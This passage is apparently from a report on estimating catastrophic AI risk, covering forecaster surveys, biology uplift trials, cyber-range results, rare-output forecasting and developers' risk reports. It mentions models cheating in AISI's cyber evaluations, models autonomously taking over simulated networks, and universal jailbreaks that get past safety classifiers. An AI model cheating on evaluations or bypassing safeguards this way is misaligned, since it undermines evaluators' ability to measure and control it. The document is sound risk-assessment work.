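The XPT also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited online. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. These numbers looked reasonable, since they fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The institute then asked the same people again, this time expressing probabilities as odds and giving eight or ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

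These estimates changed although nobody had learned anything new about AI, pandemics or nuclear war. The first fell by a factor of 750,000, from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Spread over the rest of the century, 5% is about seven times the limit of one in ten thousand per year, while 1 in 15 million is about a hundred-thousandth of it.

The lower answer isn't obviously better. It is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year, which implies an expected lifetime for humanity of more than a billion years. In a follow-up described by Karger, the institute removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. Karger mentions a similar problem with spoken percentages. In an interview, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put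 the chance of extinction at about 15%.

The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the odds or the examples had more effect. One commenter on the institute's announcement thought the odds alone would have a large effect, because people associate percentages with events that have a fair chance of happening, such as election results, and odds with events such as winning a lottery. Another expected the examples to matter more.

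How much the format affects experts also remains unknown. When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity below the announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but a commenter replied that the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one could change experts' estimates a thousandfold. The same doubt applies to the 0.3% estimate for a human-caused epidemic, although forecasters have more practice with probabilities of that size than with 1 in 15 million.

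Researchers can test ways to elicit low probabilities using rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists finding better methods among the institute's research goals. Karger said early results from a few hundred people showed that some formats give more accurate answers than others. A format that works for lightning would at least be a better choice for epidemics than one that doesn't.

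### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) names the first four models as GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard's main figure is the median of the four forecasts.

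One question is about the chance that AI will be the immediate cause of a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. On September 10, 2026, the median forecast was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. The longer period explains only a small part of the difference. Subtracting the first year leaves 0.46% over about 3.3 years, or 0.14% a year. The table converts the longer forecasts in the same way.

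| Period | Probability by the end of the period | Average yearly risk during the period | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 0.01% | 0.01% | Equal |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% | 14 times higher |
| 2031 to 2050 | 6% | 0.29% | 29 times higher |
| 2051 to 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% | 14 times higher |

If the yearly risk grew at a constant rate until the end of 2030, it would have to almost triple every year. By 2030 it would be about 0.3%, close to the average for the next two decades. That is a coherent view for someone who expects AI to become much more powerful by the end of the decade and the danger to level off after that. But 0.01% is a round number that a forecaster might choose to mean "very unlikely". If the true first-year forecast were 0.002%, the figure for 2030 would hardly change.

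For the 2050 forecast, the four models' answers range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median is 6%, the other two answers both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. People disagreed much more in the outbreak survey, but the models' narrower, fivefold range doesn't show that the true risk lies within it. The four models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their searches can turn up the same published forecasts. Estimates from the simulated experts in SaferAI's cybercrime models also varied less than those from human experts.

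The Forecasting Research Institute justifies using AI forecasts by their accuracy. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. This is a good reason to take AI forecasts as seriously as human ones, but it doesn't show that either can distinguish a 0.01% probability from a 0.001% one, because testing such small probabilities would require an enormous number of questions with known outcomes.

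AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, considers this an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and perhaps learn from them about larger risks. If the models' forecasts of billion-dollar incidents turned out to be ten times too high, people would have reason to doubt their forecasts of catastrophes. Accurate forecasts of smaller incidents would be weaker evidence that the catastrophe forecasts are right, since catastrophes may have different causes.

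Economic damage can also meet AIRO's thresholds for the smaller harms. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million of damage. Parry and colleagues' threshold of 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion implies $10 million per death. An outbreak that caused $300 billion in damage and killed few people would meet AIRO's threshold but not Parry and colleagues'.

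### Slow and rapid progress in AI

A few months earlier, the institute asked people a similar question about catastrophe through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the May and June 2026 survey round and gives separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, but equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

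| Forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The AI models' forecasts are about one and a half times the experts' for 2030 and two to three times the experts' for 2050 and 2100. Their long-run forecasts are even higher than the experts' forecasts for rapid progress. The two surveys were only about three months apart, and their questions were similar but not identical.

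The experts' risk estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, and those for 2030 are more than twelve times as high. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how fast AI will improve, which everyone will know by 2030, and the rest is about how dangerous a given level of AI would be. In their written explanations, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe of this size, while others did not.

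The same experts, who gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, gave much higher probabilities for smaller events. The median expert estimated a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon and transport accidents were in a second tier of causes.

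LEAP's cybercrime forecasts are the easiest to check because the FBI publishes total reported losses every year. These were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. If the uncertainty in the rapid case is roughly lognormal, the top of the 90% interval would be only about four times the bottom. The forecasts are this narrow because the experts were extending a known series of reported losses and didn't have to estimate how many victims never file a complaint.

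Narrow intervals may still be wrong, but the FBI's total for 2026 will be an early test of these forecasts. The experts forecast $25 billion for that year with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress.

### A panel with much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reported far higher estimates. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 types of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. On average, the experts gave a 21.0% chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities more generally. They estimated that both figures would fall to about 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

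A 21% risk over five years is almost 5% a year, about 70 times the yearly rate implied by the LEAP experts' 0.3% for 2030. Much of this gap comes from how the two studies define a catastrophe. The Delphi definition covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. LEAP's definition requires about 800 million deaths.

The $100 billion threshold is especially easy to reach. If global cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, a 4% increase sustained for five years would add $100 billion. Some experts may not have called that a catastrophe, since they could also think in terms of deaths or political harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm, whose thresholds may not be equivalent.

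LEAP's question about smaller events allows a closer comparison, because it also has a threshold of $100 billion.

| Panel | Event | Probability | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 0.3% by 2030 | 0.07% |
| AIRO | AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030 | 0.11% |
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 | 4% |
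| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 21% by 2030 | 5% |

The 70-fold gap almost disappears when the definitions are more similar. The LEAP experts didn't expect the risk to be constant, but their more detailed answers lead to a similar conclusion. Their median estimate was a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their median probability of an event by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031.

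The Delphi panel was even more pessimistic than this suggests, because its 21% covers only one of 24 types of risk, while LEAP's 16% covers AI-driven events of any type that kill at least 50 people. The chance of at least one catastrophe across all 24 types must be at least as high as the chance from the most likely type alone. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined chance, and they warn against inferring it from the separate figures because the risks are probably correlated.

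Differences in method may explain some of the remaining gap. Saeri and colleagues report averages, whereas LEAP reports medians. If six experts out of ten say 1% and the other four say 50%, the median is 1% but the average is about 21%. In the Delphi study, each expert also divided the probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts may have been reluctant to give any level a probability as low as 0.01%, which could help explain why even the least worrying of the 24 risks, with precautions in place, came out at 5% or more. The experts also judged only risks in their own field, and people may choose to specialize in a risk because it worries them.

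The study's confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the upper bound is less than twice the lower. Like the intervals in the biological study, it measures the precision of a summary of opinions. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies".

### Whether such forecasts should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They republished the essay in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They think the main effect of the numbers is to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification", though they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead.

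They start with what it would take to convince a skeptic. A forecaster can draw on past cases, as a car insurer does with accidents involving similar drivers. Choosing the cases always takes some judgment, but in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Extinction caused by AI has no comparable cases. A forecaster can learn nothing from the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

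A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts because an asteroid is a purely physical system, but no such theory exists for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. The XPT supports Narayanan and Kapoor here, since the public's answers depended heavily on the format, and accuracy on short-term questions didn't show whose judgment to trust.

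They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification that reasonable people can accept, and that a number nobody can explain does not provide one. This matters most when the policy is expensive and some groups bear more of the cost than others.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their criticism to forecasts of existential risk, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. Their objection applies more strongly to other forecasts as the harm gets larger and less familiar. It has little force for cybercrime, which has many past cases. An epidemic started by a terrorist is harder to forecast. There are a few past plots to learn from, and models like Righetti's supply some theory, but forecasters still have to rely on judgment for key inputs.

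Karger comes closest to replying in his interview. He points out that officials who discuss AI and biological weapons already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Published forecasts give them a starting point and let others see where they disagree. He compares this with surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly convincing, because economists can eventually check those forecasts against the actual inflation rate.

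Karger concedes much of the criticism. He says that researchers don't yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that officials find it hard to act on an unexplained number from a group of strangers. He advises testing a decision against both the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. If the best choice is the same at 0.3% and at 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter, but if it changes, decision-makers should be less confident. He also suspects that people whose estimates of the risk from AI differ tenfold might still support many of the same policies, such as making developers liable for harm.

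That advice works for measures that would be worthwhile at either estimate. It helps less with enforcing a limit of one in ten thousand per year, because that decision depends on whether the estimate is above or below the limit, and even the middle half of the 77 forecasters' answers fell on both sides.

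## Trials, test ranges and repeated sampling of model behaviour

Researchers can measure some of the quantities that forecasters and modelers otherwise have to guess. Trials can measure how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory, tests on a simulated network can show whether a model can break in, and repeated questioning can show how often a model gives a harmful answer. These measurements improve a risk model more when they are precise and cover more of the steps leading to harm.

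### A trial with 153 novices

The Active Site trial, whose success rates most forecasters overestimated, is the largest public trial of its kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly chosen to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

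| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Success with AI divided by success without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (about 0.97–1.60) |
| Core tasks, estimated from all five tasks together | – | – | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task of this kind, estimated the same way | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

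The first row shows the result of the trial's main test. Its interval means that AI could have reduced the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom; for a 90% interval, the ratio would be about 7. If a baseline risk of 1 in 20,000 per year changed in the same proportion, the new risk could be anywhere from 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 7,600, a range that includes the limit of 1 in 10,000.

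The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all five tasks in one statistical model gives a narrower interval than the main test. But Hong and colleagues did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Much of its information also comes from the easier tasks, because hardly anyone completed the hardest ones.

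The trial is more informative about large effects. A standard calculation from the counts gives a range for the change in the success rate from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 7. Righetti's "lab coach" threshold requires a rise of 10 points among science graduates within three months. The models of mid-2025 therefore seem to have missed it, although the participants were mostly undergraduates and had only eight weeks.

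### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

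n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one, this formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The number grows quickly as success becomes rarer.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | 47,000 |

The last two rows start from Righetti's baseline estimates for science graduates and for people without a science degree. Directly measuring a doubling of the success rate in the group where it is lowest would require putting 94,000 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks, which is impractical. Researchers could instead measure the success rate for each step separately and multiply the results, since more people succeed at a single step. They would have to account for the fact that someone who manages one step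 is more likely than average to manage the next.

Even a perfectly precise trial of this design would cover only part of the work. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, and these added steps would make success less likely. On the other hand, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and more practiced users might get more help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

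The trial also used older models. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 partway through and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 when Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. Tests done entirely on a computer are easier to repeat with new models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used ten people without a science background for written tests and 47 people with scientific and programming experience for longer coding tasks, most of whom did one task each. Groups this small give wide uncertainty intervals for any single task, and the tests leave out the manual work that makes laboratory success rare.

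### Scores on cyber ranges

Testing an AI system that acts alone is much cheaper, because it needs no human participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs these tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. AISI usually starts the model at the point where an attacker has just gained access to the network.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anterola and colleagues used this test as their evidence of the model's capability. The first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten attempts each, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. Help Net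 Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security and no planted way in. The institute spent five months on it and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run.

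| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

(The run counts come from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).)

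GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on this test range, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate there is above 78%. The upper end of that interval, 100%, is only 1.3 times the lower end, making this one of the most precise estimates available to any risk model. It won't stay useful for long, though, because a test range that one model always completes can't show whether the next model is better, except in speed and cost.

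Rapid progress is a serious problem for annual estimates. In March 2026 no model had completed even the weakly defended network. An estimate of risk for 2026 based on those results would have used a success rate of zero, which was out of date by April. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), now advises organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably obsolete.

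Scores also depend on how AISI runs the test. AISI has found that letting models use more computing power changes both their measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. It has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success rate is reliable only if someone has checked how the model succeeded.

### Attacks without defenders

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI system responding to the attack. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and one Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The result shows what the models can do in those conditions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*,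 Haigh said it wasn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

A risk model needs the probability that a real attack succeeds, which is roughly

P(attacker gets in) × P(model could finish if left alone) × P(nobody stops it in time)

The test range measures the middle factor. The last factor can vary greatly, even between networks where the middle factor is close to 100%. In an invented example, defenders have the same chance of noticing and expelling the intruder every hour, and every run takes the model's median time.

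| Average time until defenders expel the intruder | Chance that GPT-6 Astra finishes first | Chance that GPT-6.2 Astra finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 78% | 91% |
| One day | 17% | 53% |
| Four hours | 0.002% | 2% |

The two models have the same success rate on the range, but with a four-hour response the faster one would succeed about 900 times as often. A success rate measured without defenders therefore omits a difference that could matter a great deal in practice. The example is too simple, since a model that expected defenders might work more slowly to avoid attention, and one that set off alarms immediately might be stopped within an hour.

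Separate tests of evasion would help to fill this gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra, but success at evasion barely changed, from 51% to 52%. The jump from no successes to complete success on Zero Energy may therefore greatly overstate the increase in risk to a well-monitored network. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which suggests that the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened" or tested the model under different conditions.

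Other differences make real attacks easier. Zero Energy was small and had none of the neglected old systems that many companies keep. AISI also didn't test how much the models could help a skilled human. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Nobody has measured that share, and measuring it would be more useful for a risk model than another success on a test range.

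### Forecasting a model's rarest answers

Repeated sampling can measure far smaller probabilities than a trial or test range can, because a computer can send a model thousands of queries at little cost. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to predict failures that a developer's test of a thousand queries would miss but that would appear once the public sent billions.

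A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a model's answer to it shows some unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. If a model complies with a request once in every 10,000 attempts, the elicitation probability is 0.01%, and a test that samples only one answer will almost certainly miss the behavior. Some wordings are much more likely than others to elicit the behavior, so the highest elicitation probability tends to rise as the number of queries grows.

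To forecast that growth, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that one query in n reaches. Extending the line to a larger n gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability in a deployment with that many queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, in which the far ends of many different distributions take one of a few standard shapes.

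The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000. The base-10 logarithm goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. Among 10,000 queries the logarithm should be about −2.7, or 1 in 460, and among 100,000 about −1.8, or 1 in 60. If the second measurement had been 1 in 20,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 160, so a twofold error in the test becomes an almost threefold error in the forecast.

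Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about ten chemicals and nine biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A range from a tenth of the forecast to ten times it has a ratio of 100, and a 90% interval would be slightly wider. Some of the bioterrorism models have intervals at least as narrow, but Jones and colleagues could check their forecasts against the true values.

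Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than tenfold were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The average absolute errors were below two percentage points, so the worst ratios probably belong to extremely small probabilities, where such errors still matter to anyone trying to enforce a very low limit.

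Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. A model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key term. The average error was only a factor of 1.5, but the behavior was common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

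All the forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who reword their queries in response to refusals. They also tested deployments only up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set, and gave no uncertainty intervals for their forecasts.

### Later methods for rare behavior

Instead of extrapolating, researchers can use importance sampling. They choose inputs that are likely to cause the behaviour, then correct for that choice when calculating how often it occurs. If they pick a dangerous type of prompt 1,000 times as often as users send it, each failure on such a prompt counts for a thousandth as much. The correction works only if they know how often users send that type of prompt.

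*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query more efficiently, then calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a given risk level. If F is the share of queries below that level, the chance is 1 − Fⁿ. When only 1 query in 10,000 exceeds the level, a deployment with 10,000 queries has a 63% chance of including at least one. The test used 30% of 7,725 queries to make forecasts for the other 70%, so the simulated deployment was little more than twice the size of the evaluation. This is much easier than forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

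*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims for precise estimates of individual rare events, which could improve the starting points for longer forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the AI system rather than the statistical method, training it so that forecasts of its highest risk scores become more accurate. This would give the developer a better idea of how unsafe the system is, without necessarily making it safer.

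A more realistic approach is to simulate the queries a model will receive from the public. OpenAI does this to estimate how common various behaviors will be, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation becomes imprecise when the behavior is rare enough. Few realistic queries are dangerous, and testing on a collection of dangerous queries instead doesn't show how often real users send them.

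### From queries to years

If 30,000 queries produce no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 such queries. A developer can run that test in a day. Showing in the same way that an annual risk is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 years without an event, because the same year cannot be run repeatedly.

Estimating expected harm from the probability that a model gives harmful help requires several other numbers. Suppose a developer knows exactly that its model gives useful help in 1 of every 10,000 harmful queries. If serious attackers send between 1,000 and 100,000 such queries a year, they will get between 0.1 and 10 useful answers a year on average. Suppose also that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 of these answers leads to a successful attack that would otherwise have failed. The expected number of additional attacks is then between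 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 per year. This estimate spans a factor of 10,000 even though the model's rate of useful help is known exactly.

The second of those invented ranges combines several unknowns: whether the answer is correct, whether it contains something the attacker couldn't have found elsewhere, and whether the attacker then acts on it, overcomes every remaining obstacle and avoids the police. Uplift trials provide some evidence about how people use the answers, and cyber ranges can test a model without a human user, but neither measures how many people want to cause harm.

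Attackers' queries aren't independent random draws either. Someone whose request fails can try again, and a program that makes 10,000 attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance, has a 63% chance of getting at least one useful answer. If someone publishes a wording that works reliably, the probability rises for every attacker at once. A forecast based on last month's queries or a test that treats each query as a separate event would miss this change.

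Developers could close part of the gap by using their usage records to estimate how many people seriously attempt misuse. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecasts while a model is in service. But such records exist only for models that run on a company's own servers. Haigh expects freely downloadable models to match the Astra models' cyber capabilities during 2027, and people who run those on their own machines will leave no central record.

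## Risk reports by developers and safety institutes

AI developers are better placed than anyone else to estimate how much harm their models could add, because they hold the usage records and can run the models without safeguards. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly publish capability thresholds, test scores and verbal ratings. None of them publishes an annual probability, with an uncertainty interval, for the cyber or biological harm its models add.

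### Harm levels without probabilities

All three companies' frameworks name the kind of harm they are meant to prevent, but only OpenAI's gives figures for it. The table uses the 2025 versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

| Developer | Harm to prevent | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "High" or "Critical" capability |
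| Google DeepMind | Harm at a "severe" scale, with no figure | A "critical capability level" |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic" damage; for novel weapons, damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Ability to significantly help people with basic technical training; for novel weapons, ability to replace scarce experts |

OpenAI's level is far above the one in California's law. Anthropic avoids the legal definition in its risk reports and deals with it in separate compliance documents.

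Developers base decisions on the capability levels. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

Anthropic's risk reports don't rate cyber misuse. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the report has no chapter on cyberattacks, although cyber incidents explain more of the changes since February than anything else. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) does provide case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. These cases could help modelers estimate the number of attempts, but they include only the attackers Anthropic noticed.

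### How Anthropic reached "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It gives no number for either rating. In a footnote, Anthropic says that when choosing which threats to focus on, it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and sometimes reasons informally.

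For known weapons, Anthropic thinks its weaker models would add little risk even if attackers had full access to them. It can't rule out that its stronger models would help a beginner significantly, so for those it relies on safeguards, mainly classifiers (separate AI systems that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones). It assumes that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the classifiers on almost any question without making the answers much worse. Anthropic lists eight ways to get sustained help, including buying a jailbreak, stealing the model and abusing a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers. One of the eight is redacted, and Anthropic explains why it considers the others unlikely or difficult.

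One of the two numerical inputs to this argument comes from a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 is below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the uncertainty in the first score alone gives a range from 2.0 to 3.0, which includes the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. It didn't repeat the trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that the February report mainly assesses.

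The other number is an expectation that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025, though fixing the ones its own testers found had taken longer than it hoped. This figure is hard to convert into a reduction in risk. If jailbreaks are available one day in ten, a patient attacker gets about nine days of help over three months, which might be enough if they can save up their questions but useless if they need advice every day. Anthropic says it has no confident view on whether a single session could produce a usable plan.

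It also reports that experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't easily learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier "may create a false sense of security". One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can do this, but not what share of those who try would succeed.

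### A range centered on one in ten thousand

Anthropic's August report went further and gave numbers for novel weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a three-step calculation in which the outcome is the use of a weapon much more damaging than COVID-19.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given group or state tries | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
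| Chance of use per decade after success | 5% | 20% |
| Product for one group or state, per decade | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Range Anthropic cites, per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| The same range per year | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

The cited range is ten times the product at both ends, so Anthropic presumably assumes about ten potential attackers. On a log scale, the middle of the yearly range is exactly the 1 in 10,000 limit, and the risk could be 20 times higher or lower than that.

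The cited range allows for errors in the same direction at every step. If each step's range were a 90% interval and the errors were independent, the top of the combined interval would be about 34 times the bottom, instead of 400 times. The interval would run from about 1 in 59,000 to 1 in 1,700 a year and would still include the limit.

Mowshowitz thinks the inputs are too low. He points out that Anthropic itself considers it likely that some states already have secret weapons programs, which makes a 1–10% chance of an attempt hard to defend. Not every such program aims for something worse than COVID-19, but if one of the ten states or groups were certain to try, the low end of the range would rise about tenfold, to roughly 1 in 2,000 per decade. He also considers the estimated chance of use too low, particularly for accidental releases.

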